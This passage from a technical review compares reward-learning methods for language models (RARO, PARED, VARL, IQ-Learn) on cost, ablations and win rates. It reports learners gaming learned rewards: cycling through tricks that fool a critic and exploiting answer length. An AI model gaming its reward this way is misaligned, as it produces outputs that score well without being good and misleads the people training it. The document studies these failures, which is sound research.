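Other exploits don't involve length. In RARO, the learner cycled through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the critic, which stopped detecting old tricks as it learned to detect new ones. Cai and colleagues therefore drew half of the critic's training pairs from all the learner's past answers. Without this, the smallest model's mathematics score fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as the score from fine-tuning. Even with the past answers included, the rewards swung up and down during training on poetry.

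Length exploitation also occurred with VARL. Wiliński and colleagues report that training became unstable when its classifier was given whole stories, and was more stable when given summarised features.

### The extra computation

In timings by Wulfmeier and colleagues, an offline IQ-Learn update took 4% longer than a cloning update on the smallest T5 model and 31% longer on the largest. Learned rewards slow training much more when the method also has to generate new text. On both models, an IQ-Learn update plus the time to generate a batch of answers took more than three times as long as a cloning update.

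PARED takes more computation than fine-tuning. It runs for 1,250 steps with 64 answers each, and a 27-billion-parameter model scores all 80,000 answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas fine-tuning makes one pass through 4,000 finished answers. In RARO, the critic writes out its reasoning before each verdict. On Countdown, RARO also needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker.

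### The reward or the learner's own outputs

Unlike cloning, reinforcement learning uses a reward and trains the learner on its own outputs. Some of the experiments change only one of these two factors.

Offline IQ-Learn never trains on the model's own outputs, so its better translations must come from the penalty that links each token to the next. When Wulfmeier and colleagues added the model's own outputs, accuracy hardly changed, but the answers became noticeably more varied. The outputs did seem to help in learning a reward that reflects quality. With them, the rank correlation between an answer's learned reward and a standard measure of summary quality was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a reward derived from the clone. In mathematics the correlation was only 0.17, perhaps because the measure there depends only on the final number.

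The cause of PARED's results is harder to identify, because its learner trains on its own outputs and also benefits from the model that scores them. As a control, Wiliński and colleagues trained the learner to maximise a fixed reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This reward used nothing from the demonstrations. The table shows the win rates against the starting model for learners trained with each of the two rewards.

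| Learner and starting point | Fixed reward | Reward learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemma | 68.4% | 51.7% |
| Gemma after fine-tuning | 75.9% | 61.8% |

Learning the reward from demonstrations helped in only one of the four cases. For Qwen without fine-tuning, the scoring model and training on its own answers could explain the whole improvement. For Gemma, the fixed reward did much better than the learned one.

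Where the learned reward helped, it may have done so for reasons other than closer imitation. After training on this reward, the fine-tuned Qwen model gave answers that the judge preferred, but their distance from the demonstrations, measured on the eight features, had roughly tripled. Direct preference optimisation also raised the fine-tuned model's win rate, from 79.0% to 82.0%, without a scoring model or new outputs. It treated the demonstrations as preferred answers and the starting model's answers as rejected ones.

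One can also test a learned reward without further training by using it to choose among finished answers. Wiliński and colleagues had another model write 16 answers to each prompt. The judge preferred the highest-reward answer to a random alternative in 58.2% of decided comparisons. This benefit is modest, given that the classifier could tell demonstrations from the model's answers quite well. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. It ranked the demonstration higher in about 87% of pairs when the other answer came from a different model, but in 68% in a control where GPT-5.1 wrote both answers, one of them without the instructions used for the demonstrations.

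RARO's critic was more useful for choosing answers. When it picked the best of 16 in a knockout tournament, the smallest model's mathematics score rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. Cai and colleagues also trained models on their own reasoning with a simpler reward, based on how probable the reasoning made the expert's answer. The largest model scored 49.3% in mathematics with this method, compared with 42.3% with fine-tuning and 57.5% with RARO. Training with the simpler reward therefore accounts for about half of RARO's advantage over fine-tuning in that test. In Countdown, the model learned almost nothing from the simpler reward and solved only 2.2% of the puzzles.

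How much a learner gains from training on its own outputs may depend on whether it can undo a mistake. Wulfmeier and colleagues built a small artificial task in two versions, only one of which let the learner return after a wrong move. Adding the learner's own attempts to the training data raised its success rate by more than 11% when it could return and by much less when it couldn't. Ordinary text generation resembles the second case, because a language model can't delete a word it has written. SequenceMatch, an earlier method based on IQ-Learn, adds a token that lets the model go back and replace a previous one.
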